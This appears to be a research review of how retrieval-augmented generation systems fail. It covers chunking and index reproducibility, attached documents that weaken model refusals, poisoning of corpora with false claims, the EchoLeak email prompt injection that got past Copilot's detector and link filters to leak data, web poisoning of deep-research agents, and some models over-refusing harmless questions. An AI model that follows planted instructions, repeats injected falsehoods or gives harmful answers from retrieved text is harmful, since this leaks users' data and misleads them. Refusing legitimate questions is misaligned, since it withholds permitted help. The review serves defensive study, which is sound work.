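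The usual precaution is overlap, where each chunk repeats the end of the one before. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit from overlap on Natural Questions. But most of those questions ask for single facts, so the result is weak evidence about whether overlap helps with exceptions in a statute. Chunking laws by their own structure looks more promising. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) found that search on the German Civil Code worked best when chunks matched its sections and subsections, while fixed-length chunks routinely separated conditions from their consequences.

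A minor chunking setting can remove a qualification from the index. *A Systems-Level Analysis* describes a pipeline that discards chunks of fewer than 20 tokens. If a warning such as "Do not give to children under twelve" ended up in a chunk of its own, it would be discarded before any search. The pipeline also checks whether the known answer to each test question survives chunking, which any team could do with little effort.

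### What a reranker moves up

A reranker changes which retrieved chunks reach the model without changing the index. In *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026), which tested its own fine-tuned Llama 3 model, replacing a standard reranker with that model raised a score for answer correctness from 0.70 to 0.85. The gains are often smaller. In *Out of Style* (2025), reranking improved retrieval by 7.40% on questions in their original wording, but answers by only 1.83%. *EncouRAGe* (2025) found that reranking brought no notable gain on questions about tables and made the system two to four times slower.

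The most useful finding for safety is a case where reranking made the results worse. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) tested reranking on documents from WYDOT, Wyoming's transportation department, where the right answer depends on the year and version. The first search already put the right edition near the top, but the reranker judged chunks by topic and moved up passages from the wrong year or version.

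A shop that keeps old returns policies in its corpus could have the same trouble. Last year's page and this year's are equally relevant to a question about returns, but only this year's is right. The new reranker might well raise the average score on a general test set despite this problem. The shop needs test questions whose answers differ between versions of the policy, or a filter that removes expired pages before the reranker sees them.

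### Rebuilding an index from the same vectors

An exact search compares the question with every chunk. That takes too long on very large collections, so many systems use approximate search, which checks only some of the chunks. In a common method called HNSW, the index links each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows the links towards the question. The search can miss a close match if no link on its path leads there. The links depend on the order in which vectors were added, so two indexes with identical contents can return different chunks.

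Suzuki (2026) measured this in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, using 4,977 chunks of US medical-device documents and 33 questions. The table shows how many questions had the same top six chunks, in the same order, as in the first index. The first column is for hnswlib, an HNSW library, and the other two are for the search engine Elasticsearch.

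| What changed | hnswlib | Elasticsearch, vectors | Elasticsearch, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing: same order, one writer | 33 | 30 | 33 |
| documents entered in reverse order | 5 | 26 | 33 |
| a document added, then deleted | 33 | 30 | 32 |
| three shards instead of one | not tested | 27 | 3 |

Keyword search is affected too, as the BM25 column shows. Elasticsearch keeps deleted documents for a time, and they still affect how rare each word appears to be. After one addition and deletion, the BM25 scores changed for all 33 questions, though the ranking changed for only one. Shards also affect how rare a word appears, because by default each shard counts words separately.

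Wang and colleagues rebuilt several kinds of approximate index with the FAISS library, using fixed random seeds and the same stored vectors, and got identical results in all five runs. Under similarly controlled conditions, Suzuki's hnswlib index also returned the same results every time. Approximate search can therefore be repeatable if the team controls how it builds the index. Searching more of the links also helps. At ten times the default search depth or more, every hnswlib rebuild matched exact search on all 33 questions. For a corpus of a few thousand chunks, exact search is simpler and fast enough.

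The vectors can change with the hardware, because different GPUs round numbers differently. Suzuki's system made 776 judgments, each using six retrieved chunks to decide whether a device's documents met a requirement. On a different GPU model, with the same software and settings, it retrieved different chunks for 126 judgments, and 34 judgments changed. However, 30 of those 34 had identical prompts on both machines, so the language model's own calculations caused most of the changes. Two machines with the new GPU model gave exactly the same results.

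Suzuki works for the company that sells this system, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the findings yet. The counts in the table are rough because they come from only 33 questions. But a team can easily run the same check on its own index by building it twice and comparing the results.

### The configuration to record

Suzuki defines a configuration as everything, apart from the inputs, that can change an output, so it includes software versions as well as settings. *Configuring RAG Systems* (2026) describes a bug that let the first chunk grow beyond the size the user had set. Fixing the bug would change the chunks even though the recorded size stayed at 128 tokens.

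To treat two systems as having the same retrieval, a team needs the same corpus and a match on all of these:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | software version, and the model that reads scanned pages |
| Chunking | rule, maximum and minimum size, overlap, added labels, software version |
| Embedding model | exact version, provider and route, vector length, number format, any text added to the question |
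| Adapter, if used | its version, and the two embedding models it connects |
| Index | type, build settings, order of entry, random seed, number of writers and shards, treatment of deleted documents |
| Search | exact or approximate, search depth, *k*, filters, weights for keywords and vectors, rule for ties |
| Reranker, if used | exact version, how many chunks it receives and how many it keeps |
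| Hardware and serving | GPU model, driver, and how the server groups requests |

To compare whole systems, the team also has to record the prompt, the language model and its settings.

Some rows will have gaps because a customer can't inspect the weights of a hosted embedding model, and a deployer that relies on live web search can't record the search company's index. To detect changes in a hosted model, the team can embed the same hundred sentences every day and compare the vectors with the first day's. Small differences may be rounding, but a large one means the provider has changed something.

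Even if the list matches, the two systems may behave differently. To check, the team can run its regression questions through both and compare the retrieved chunks. *Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA* (2025) suggests looking for a changed chunking rule or embedding model when recall in the top ten differs by more than 1.5 percentage points. That threshold is sensible for research, but average recall can stay within 1.5 points even when one important chunk is no longer retrieved. For questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, the team should require the same chunks in the same order, and treat any difference as a new snapshot that needs the repeat-corrected audit.

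## Harmless documents and the refusal of harmful requests

The changes to documents and search settings described so far affect whether a system answers correctly. Safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Researchers mostly run these tests on the model alone, without documents. Once a deployer attaches a search index, the model gets the same question along with several passages and an instruction to answer from them, and it may no longer refuse.

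An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. The researchers chose the paragraphs by keyword search and planted no text in the corpus. A safety classifier then labelled each response safe or unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe responses with documents than without them. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe responses in seven of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

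The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful answers. But when An and colleagues checked the retrieved paragraphs, they found that 94.7% of the sets of five contained no harmful answer to the question. The table shows how often five of the models gave an unsafe response:

| Model | No documents | Five harmless paragraphs | At least one harmful paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
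| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful paragraphs had a larger effect than harmless ones, but they were rare, so 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses came when the retrieved paragraphs were harmless. Some of these harmless sets may have contained part of an answer, because a paragraph counted as harmful only if two AI judges both flagged it.

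An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose. For example, one model was given a document on climate change denial and how to counter it, and wrote a misleading speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful details it had learned in training, although it was told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't prepare models for summarising sources, but they didn't test this.

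Gemma-7B's low figures are misleading because some of its apparent safety came from failing to find the answer. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found a similar effect with different models. Attaching three Wikipedia documents raised Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of harmful responses on one question set from 14.3% to 51.0%. For a Qwen agent trained to search, removing unsafe documents from the results reduced the rate on another question set only from 32.4% to 31.7%.

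### The same question under four conditions

Both studies used whatever the search returned, so it is hard to separate the effect of retrieving a harmful answer from that of retrieving text on a related topic. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) instead chose the documents in advance. They had a Claude model write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help answer, then selected 346 of the 987 resulting questions to balance 20 kinds of harm.

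Five open models answered each question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless articles on subjects such as birds. When given documents, the models were instructed to use only those.

Accuracy in the next table is the share of responses that gave the specific harmful information the question asked for, so a high score is bad.

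| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Every model gave correct harmful answers far more often when the article contained the answer. "Answer present" is a loose description, because an AI check found that the article fully answered 200 of the questions and only partly answered the other 146.

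### A correct answer and a harmful one

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmfulness separately, counting a response as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. By this measure, 17.4% of responses across all models and conditions were unsafe, while the accuracy figures in the table average 24.3%.

Some of the accurate but unflagged responses described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the classifiers probably should have flagged many of them. Others gave the information with a note that it was for educational purposes only. The classifiers disagreed with each other fairly often, so the measured rate of unsafe responses depends on which classifiers a tester uses.

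A response can also be harmful without being accurate. When Qwen received articles on the same topic, its accuracy barely changed, but the classifiers flagged clearly more of its responses than without documents. Without documents, it refused to answer a question about a chemical weapon. With related articles, its response stated that they didn't contain the answer but then gave general guidance. Phi-4 was also slightly more harmful with related articles than without documents, while the other three models returned to roughly their no-document level or below.

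Without documents, Phi-4 declined one violent request as inappropriate. When it had articles about gardening, it declined because they didn't contain the information. Both responses are safe, but only the first shows that the model was unwilling to help.

### Why refusals might weaken

Harmful information in the documents is the best-supported explanation. It raised the rate of harmful responses in all five models in the benchmark and in every model An and colleagues tested.

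Another possibility is topic drift, where harmless text about a dangerous subject leads the model to use harmful knowledge it already has. An and colleagues' results support this for most of their models, but the benchmark supports it clearly only for Qwen.

The two studies' results may differ because they chose their questions and documents differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser dropped any question that the related articles even partly answered, while An and colleagues' harmless paragraphs may have included partial answers. The benchmark also leaves out requests to write harmful content, such as the climate speech, for which a harmless document can provide useful material. Topic drift probably affects some models, but we don't know how many.

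Context length could also matter, since a longer prompt may be less like the short ones used in safety training. The random articles led to the fewest harmful responses, which is evidence against length being the only cause. But the lengths weren't matched. In a sample record from the benchmark, the random articles total about 8,000 characters and the related ones about 34,000. A model told to answer only from articles about gardening also has little material for a harmful answer, so it could give few harmful responses even if it had become less likely to refuse.

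Other studies suggest that the effect of length depends on the model. *LongSafety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew, while for some other models the relevance of the text seemed to matter more than its length. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded agents' prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by at least half, from about 80%. These prompts are also far longer than five paragraphs of Wikipedia.

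*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares five models on their own with the same models run as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. It claims that the agents' decline in safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". On one set of unsafe prompts, refusals fell from 96% to 68% when Qwen2.5-3B could search Wikipedia, and from 96% to 85% when GPT-4o-mini could. Refusals also fell for larger models, but by less. On a set of harmful web tasks, they fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and from 91% to 70% for the largest.

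To find out why refusals fell, Yu and colleagues varied the search that supplied documents to a Llama model. Retrieving one document noticeably reduced refusals, and retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds reduced them only slightly more. A more accurate search didn't make the model less safe.

This shows that the amount of text and the quality of the search mattered little in their system. The content may still have mattered, because they never gave the model random documents for comparison. In the benchmark, content made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B gave correct harmful answers 41.3% of the time when the article contained the answer and 0.3% of the time with random articles.

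Besides documents, Yu and colleagues' agents had search tools and instructions for using them, which the bare models lacked. Yu and colleagues suggest that an instruction to retrieve and answer may override safety instructions. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that tool descriptions in a machine-readable format can weaken refusals, and that the added length doesn't explain the effect. A future study could separate the documents' effect from that of the tools and instructions by keeping both the same and making the search return nothing.

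### What a test of the bare model can support

If a deployer wants to cite a supplier's refusal tests in its safety case, these studies are good reason to repeat the tests with the deployer's own documents attached, even if those documents are ordinary encyclopedia pages.

Safety rankings of models may also change when documents are added. Of the eleven models An and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B was the safest without documents but only the fourth safest with them. In the benchmark, Qwen had the third-lowest rate of unsafe responses without documents and the highest when given either the answer or related articles. Results without documents are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, since Phi-4 and Llama-3.1 were the benchmark's two safest models both with and without documents.

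Red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, can also give misleading results if the model is tested without documents. An and colleagues generated prompts that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when it had no documents, but most of these prompts failed once documents were attached. A supplier that fixes the weaknesses found in the model alone may therefore miss the ones that matter in a RAG system.

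How much the overall rate changes depends on the corpus. Let $p$ be the share of harmful requests for which the retrieved text contains the answer, and suppose that the rest retrieve text on the same topic without it. With the benchmark's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the expected share of correct harmful answers is

$$41.3\%\times p + 4.3\%\times(1-p)$$

This equals the bare model's 6.4% when $p$ is about 5.7%. The system gives more correct harmful answers overall than the bare model if the corpus contains answers to a larger share of the harmful requests, and fewer if the share is smaller. The calculation is rough because real requests will differ from the benchmark's.

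The overall rate can change little while the rate for some requests rises sharply. If a team adds a set of encyclopedia pages and $p$ rises from 2% to 4%, the overall rate goes from 5.0% to 5.8%, still below the bare model's rate. But for the requests that the new pages answer, the rate rises from 4.3% to 41.3%.

Retrieved documents can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that do this because some of the retrieved text is harmful. A hospital assistant with this fault might refuse a nurse's question about treating an overdose. Tests should therefore include legitimate questions on dangerous subjects.

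The benchmark doesn't show how today's commercial assistants would do. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because sending them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they ran each test once, without the input and output filters that a deployed system would probably have. An and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, but all three models date from 2024. Claude's small increase suggests that a model can keep refusing when documents are attached. Providers could run the benchmark on their own current models, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser encourage researchers with internal access to do so.

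A deployer can add harmful requests to its release test and run them on every new snapshot, with the provider's permission where the terms require it. The deployer should record whether the system refused and why. If the system refuses only because its documents don't contain the answer, the next update could add that answer.

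## Planted documents in private collections

The Wikipedia paragraphs that weakened refusals were ordinary text that nobody had added to cause harm. But anyone who can add text to a corpus can also add text meant to cause harm. For an assistant that searches a company's wiki, shared folders and mailboxes, that may include hundreds of employees, as well as suppliers and anyone who sends an email.

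A planted document can do harm through a false claim, which the model may repeat as its answer, or through text that the model treats as an instruction and may follow. Security researchers call the second case indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in a retrieved document and not from the user. A false claim mostly affects answers about its own subject, while an injected instruction can affect anything the system is able to do, including how it handles the other documents in the prompt.

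### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of planted false claims. The researchers chose a wrong answer to each of 100 questions and planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The retriever returned five texts for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. In this version of the test, the attacker could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the model.

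The size of the corpus gave almost no protection. When Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a corpus of 21 million texts, it still succeeded 95% of the time. A planted text competes only with the few genuine texts that rank highest for the same question.

A planted text succeeds only if it is retrieved and leads the model to the wrong answer. Texts that the retriever nearly always found but that contained no false claim succeeded only 3% of the time, while texts that contained the claim but were not altered to help the retriever find them succeeded 69% of the time. The 69% rate is worrying even without an attacker, because a sincere but mistaken document also contains a false claim in ordinary prose.

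Five planted texts can fill all five places in the prompt, so the model may never see a genuine source. Retrieving more texts makes the attack succeed less often, but when the system retrieved 50 texts on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the attack still succeeded 41% to 43% of the time. Retrieving more texts also costs more because it makes the prompt longer.

Attack papers also tend to assume that the attacker knows the question. The exact wording doesn't matter much, since rewording the questions reduced success on the first corpus only from 97% to 87%. Many questions to a private assistant are also easy to guess, such as how long a shop's customers have to return something.

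### One document and newer models

An attacker may be able to add only one document, which *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats as the realistic case. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested this case on eight models, with one planted document of at most 100 words and five retrieved texts. They compared five attacks, and the table gives the results of four on Natural Questions. Their own attack, DenialRAG, openly contradicts the correct answer, while the "false update" attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks* presents that answer as out of date.

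| Model | Plain false claim | DenialRAG | False update | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 89% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 55% | 44% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49% | 60% | 60% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 69% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 44% | 76% | 54% |

Newer models resisted some attacks better. Averaged over three question sets, DenialRAG succeeded 83.5% of the time on four cheaper models and 53.2% on four frontier ones. But GPT-5.2 followed the planted instruction more than twice as often as the older GPT-4o.

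GPT-5.5 resisted open contradictions fairly well, but it resisted false updates, which claim that the facts have changed, badly. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a contradiction against what it learned in training, but can't check a claimed update this way. This is hard to fix by improving the model, because people use retrieval so that the model will accept newer facts. The problem may be worse in private collections, because the test questions were about public facts, and a model has probably never learned a company's internal rules.

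The reported attack success rates are probably somewhat too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. They also counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned the false claim only to reject it. When people checked GPT-4's answers in the *PoisonedRAG* study, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The difference could be larger for newer models if their responses discuss conflicting sources more often.

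A further test varied the number of retrieved texts from one to 20. DenialRAG's success rate stayed between 83% and 93% on two small models, so genuine texts did little to weaken the planted document's effect once the model had both. The test always put the planted document in the prompt and therefore didn't measure how often a retriever would find it.

### Why an average accuracy test misses the document

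A planted document that targets one question rarely changes the answers to others. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that their planted texts did not target. None of the answers changed in the main version of the attack, and 0.4% changed in a version where the attacker could inspect the retriever.

Suppose the shop's customers ask 20,000 different questions, and the team tests 400 of them at random after each update. The test has a 2% chance of including the one question an attacker chose. Even then, one new wrong answer lowers the accuracy score by only a quarter of a percentage point. Ning and Li's score changed by more than that when they added ordinary web pages.

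The release test described earlier does better, because it covers new chunks and people read the changed answers. But those people still have to know which answer is right. If someone plants a page stating that the returns period is now seven days, the changed answer will seem to reflect a genuine policy change, so they have to ask whoever sets the policy.

### The email that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching emails and files that the employee has permission to read. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could make Copilot leak data by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw, which is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711.

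The attacker only needed to add the email to the corpus. It contained no malware and read like normal business correspondence. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email, the model received it alongside internal material and followed the instructions hidden in it. Copilot's answer then included a web address containing confidential details. To display the answer, the employee's software contacted that address, which sent the details to an outside server without the employee having to click anything.

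An attacker could have obtained information from any emails and files that Copilot could access for that employee. Access permissions would not have stopped this, because the employee was entitled to read both the outside email and the internal files. The weakness came from putting text that anyone can send into the same prompt as restricted text. The researchers got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of permitted web addresses.

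Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery. The flaw became public on 11 June. Customers did not need to install anything, and Microsoft knew of no attack that had used the flaw. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database listed it at 7.5.

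Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind to need no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email and could expose the contents of an inbox, but only if the user clicked a link. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

The employee would probably not have noticed EchoLeak, since the only visible sign might have been an image that failed to load. The employer may see even less if the assistant runs entirely on the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. The data left from the provider's servers, so the organisation's own network monitoring might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the fix came in early August.

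Copilot has had other flaws that could disclose information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one that also scored 9.3, and Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* concerns another. Neither entry attributes the flaw to planted text, so they are weak evidence that the same problem came back.

### Controlling who can write, and filtering what they write

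Restricting who can add or change documents works against both planted false claims and planted instructions. This is hardly possible for a large wiki or a mailbox, but a hospital could do it for its list of approved doses by having a pharmacist sign off on every change. The deployer would need a record of who wrote each document, and urgent corrections would take longer.

In a mailbox, the deployer can keep outside messages separate from internal ones. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. They note that Copilot may then ignore relevant information, but they don't measure this effect. An employee who wants a summary of a supplier's emails, for example, needs those emails in the prompt.

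A system that relies on filters accepts documents from anyone and tries to catch the bad ones afterwards. The filters that Zou and colleagues tested were weak. Removing duplicate texts left the attack's success rate at 97%, because the planted texts were all different. A filter for unnatural prose could catch most planted texts only by also flagging many genuine ones.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested stronger defences, including AstuteRAG, which has the model compare the retrieved texts with its own knowledge before it answers. On Natural Questions, AstuteRAG cut the success rate of false updates from 82% to 4% with GPT-5.2, but only from 83% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. They didn't test AstuteRAG with GPT-5.5, the model on which false updates outperformed other attacks by the most.

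The defence tests measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how often the defended system rejected a true document. This omission matters because a model that favours what it learned in training over retrieved documents may also reject a correct report that a country has a new president.

### Limiting each document to one vote

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a different defense, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage, so a planted passage can't affect the answers drawn from the others. One version then counts the keywords in these answers, discards the rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

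With their settings, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least 20% of the separate answers, not counting any "I don't know", or in at least three of them. For example, if nine genuine passages and one planted passage each produced an answer, a keyword would need to appear in at least two of the ten answers.

| Keyword | Answers from genuine passages | Most the attacker can reach | Does it survive? |
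|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (true) | 7 | 8 | always |
| 14 days (from an old page) | 1 | 2 | if the attacker wants it to |
| 7 days (the attacker's claim) | 0 | 1 | never |

The attacker can decide only whether "14 days" survives. A tester can therefore generate the final answer for both possible keyword lists, and if both answers are correct, nothing the attacker puts in one passage can make this system answer wrongly. Xiang and colleagues call the share of questions that pass such a check the certified accuracy:

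$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_i} M(r,a_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_i$ contains every answer that an attacker could make the system give to question $i$, $a_i$ is the correct answer, and $M$ is 1 if the answer $r$ contains $a_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum gives the worst case. The check needs the correct answer, so a team can run it on test questions but not on live ones.

With one planted passage among ten, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer questions. The defence lowered ordinary accuracy on short answers by up to seven points and made responses 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. The loss was larger in longer writing. When Mistral wrote short biographies, its quality score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version of the defence.

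RobustRAG's guarantee depends on how many planted passages the retriever returns, and it no longer holds when five of the ten retrieved passages are planted. *PoisonedRAG* plants five texts per question, which would be enough if the retriever returned them all. The guarantee also covers only questions that a single passage can answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced the success rates of all their attacks to between 6% and 21% on Natural Questions, but attacks still succeeded up to 44% of the time on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine passages.

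Voting has a more basic problem in private collections. Xiang and colleagues retrieved their passages with Google Search, and many web pages repeat the same fact, but a company may state a rule in only one document. Suppose that for the question about the faulty kettle, eight general pages lead to "thirty days" and the page on electrical goods leads to "two years". One appearance among nine answers is too few, so "two years" is discarded and the customer gets the wrong answer, even though nobody planted anything. A deployer that wants this protection should first test it on questions whose answers are exceptions to a general rule.

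### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a planted document gets through, the deployer needs to find it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called RAGForensics. When a user reports a wrong answer, the tool repeats the search for that question, and a language model judges whether each retrieved text pushes the system towards that answer. The tool removes the texts that do and searches again, until it has a full set of texts that don't. If the top five results are all planted, this might take only ten judgments, however large the corpus is.

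Zhang and colleagues tested the tool with three attacks on three question sets. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. After the flagged texts are removed, the system answers the question again. If it gives the same wrong answer, the tool rules out planted text as the cause.

The judging model is told to consider only whether a text supports the reported answer, not whether the text is true. The tool should therefore also find honest mistakes, such as an outdated policy page. But if a customer reports a correct answer as wrong, the tool may remove the documents that support it, so a person should review the texts before anyone deletes them.

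The tool also can't find a planted text that someone has already removed, because it searches only the current corpus. It depends on a user noticing that an answer is wrong, so it would have been little help with EchoLeak, where the employee could have received a normal-looking answer and had nothing to report.

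## Answering from the live web

A deployer whose assistant searches the live web can't delete a planted document, as it could in its own collection, or restore a page that has changed. It usually has no copy of what was there last week. Millions of publishers own the pages and a search company owns the index, and none of them has to tell the deployer about a change.

### One sentence on a popular page

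Deep-research agents split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests whether running many searches protects these agents from a single bad page. It uses 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or choosing antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites where users post the content, mostly Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on one subject.

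Zhang and colleagues then used those pages to promote invented products and businesses. Their software intercepted the search results, and whenever an agent's own search returned the chosen page, it added about 13 words to the snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each result. They posted nothing online. In one test, they added a recommendation for Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas, and the agent's report repeated the recommendation and cited the Reddit thread.

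The table shows the results with one altered page per subject:

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented product, all runs | Report named it, when the search returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate from the last column, 38% to 51%. Over all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%.

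That is far below the 97% in Zou and colleagues' fixed collection, but this attacker's task is harder because the attacker writes one passage for a whole subject, not for a known question, and can't be sure the search will return the page. No report named the invented product unless the search had returned the altered page. Altering three pages raised STORM's overall rate to 45.8%. The attacker may do somewhat worse in practice, because the model that wrote the added text had seen 80% of the test questions.

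The attacker also edits an existing page without changing its address, so a deployer that compared the agent's lists of sources from before and after the edit might see no difference.

Results varied widely by subject. When the search returned an altered page, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the search never returned an altered page, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate those results.

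All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer model might be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack commercial agents without publishing false text, so they counted citations instead. Sites with user-written content supplied 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (three of 748). The two products probably differ a lot in how exposed they are to false text on such sites, although an agent can use a page without citing it.

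After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported similar attacks on their pages and changed their moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack with 460 questions adapted from such forums. Co-STORM's reports named a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

### Three changes in public answers

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of how ten chatbots handled false claims from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. The auditors tested 15 false narratives, according to Shumlianskyi (2025) in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots identified the claims as disinformation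 in 48.2% of cases and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

The audit doesn't show how often ordinary users get such answers, because NewsGuard chose its questions to match claims that the network promotes. If one question in a thousand touched on such a claim, about one answer in 3,000 would repeat it at the audit's rate. Some researchers also dispute the cause. They think the uneven quality of information online is the larger risk, and that better coverage of underreported subjects would help more than focusing on foreign manipulation. This is plausible, since a false page on a neglected subject has few good pages to compete with.

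Early in 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that a single web page can change what AI systems answer. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a contest that never took place. Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews above Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Only Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Retraining is unlikely to explain such a fast change, so the systems had almost certainly retrieved the page.

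In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. During the interview, the host searched for a second hoax, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and AI Overviews repeated it. Another reporter published a page naming herself as the hot-dog champion, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and some blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. A published correction can therefore increase the number of pages that repeat a false claim.

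One reader's comment suggests that the correction eventually worked. On 25 February, an anonymous commenter on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted an answer from xAI's chatbot Grok that described Germain's page as deliberately fake. This is weak evidence, because it is a single comment and Grok may never have repeated the claim.

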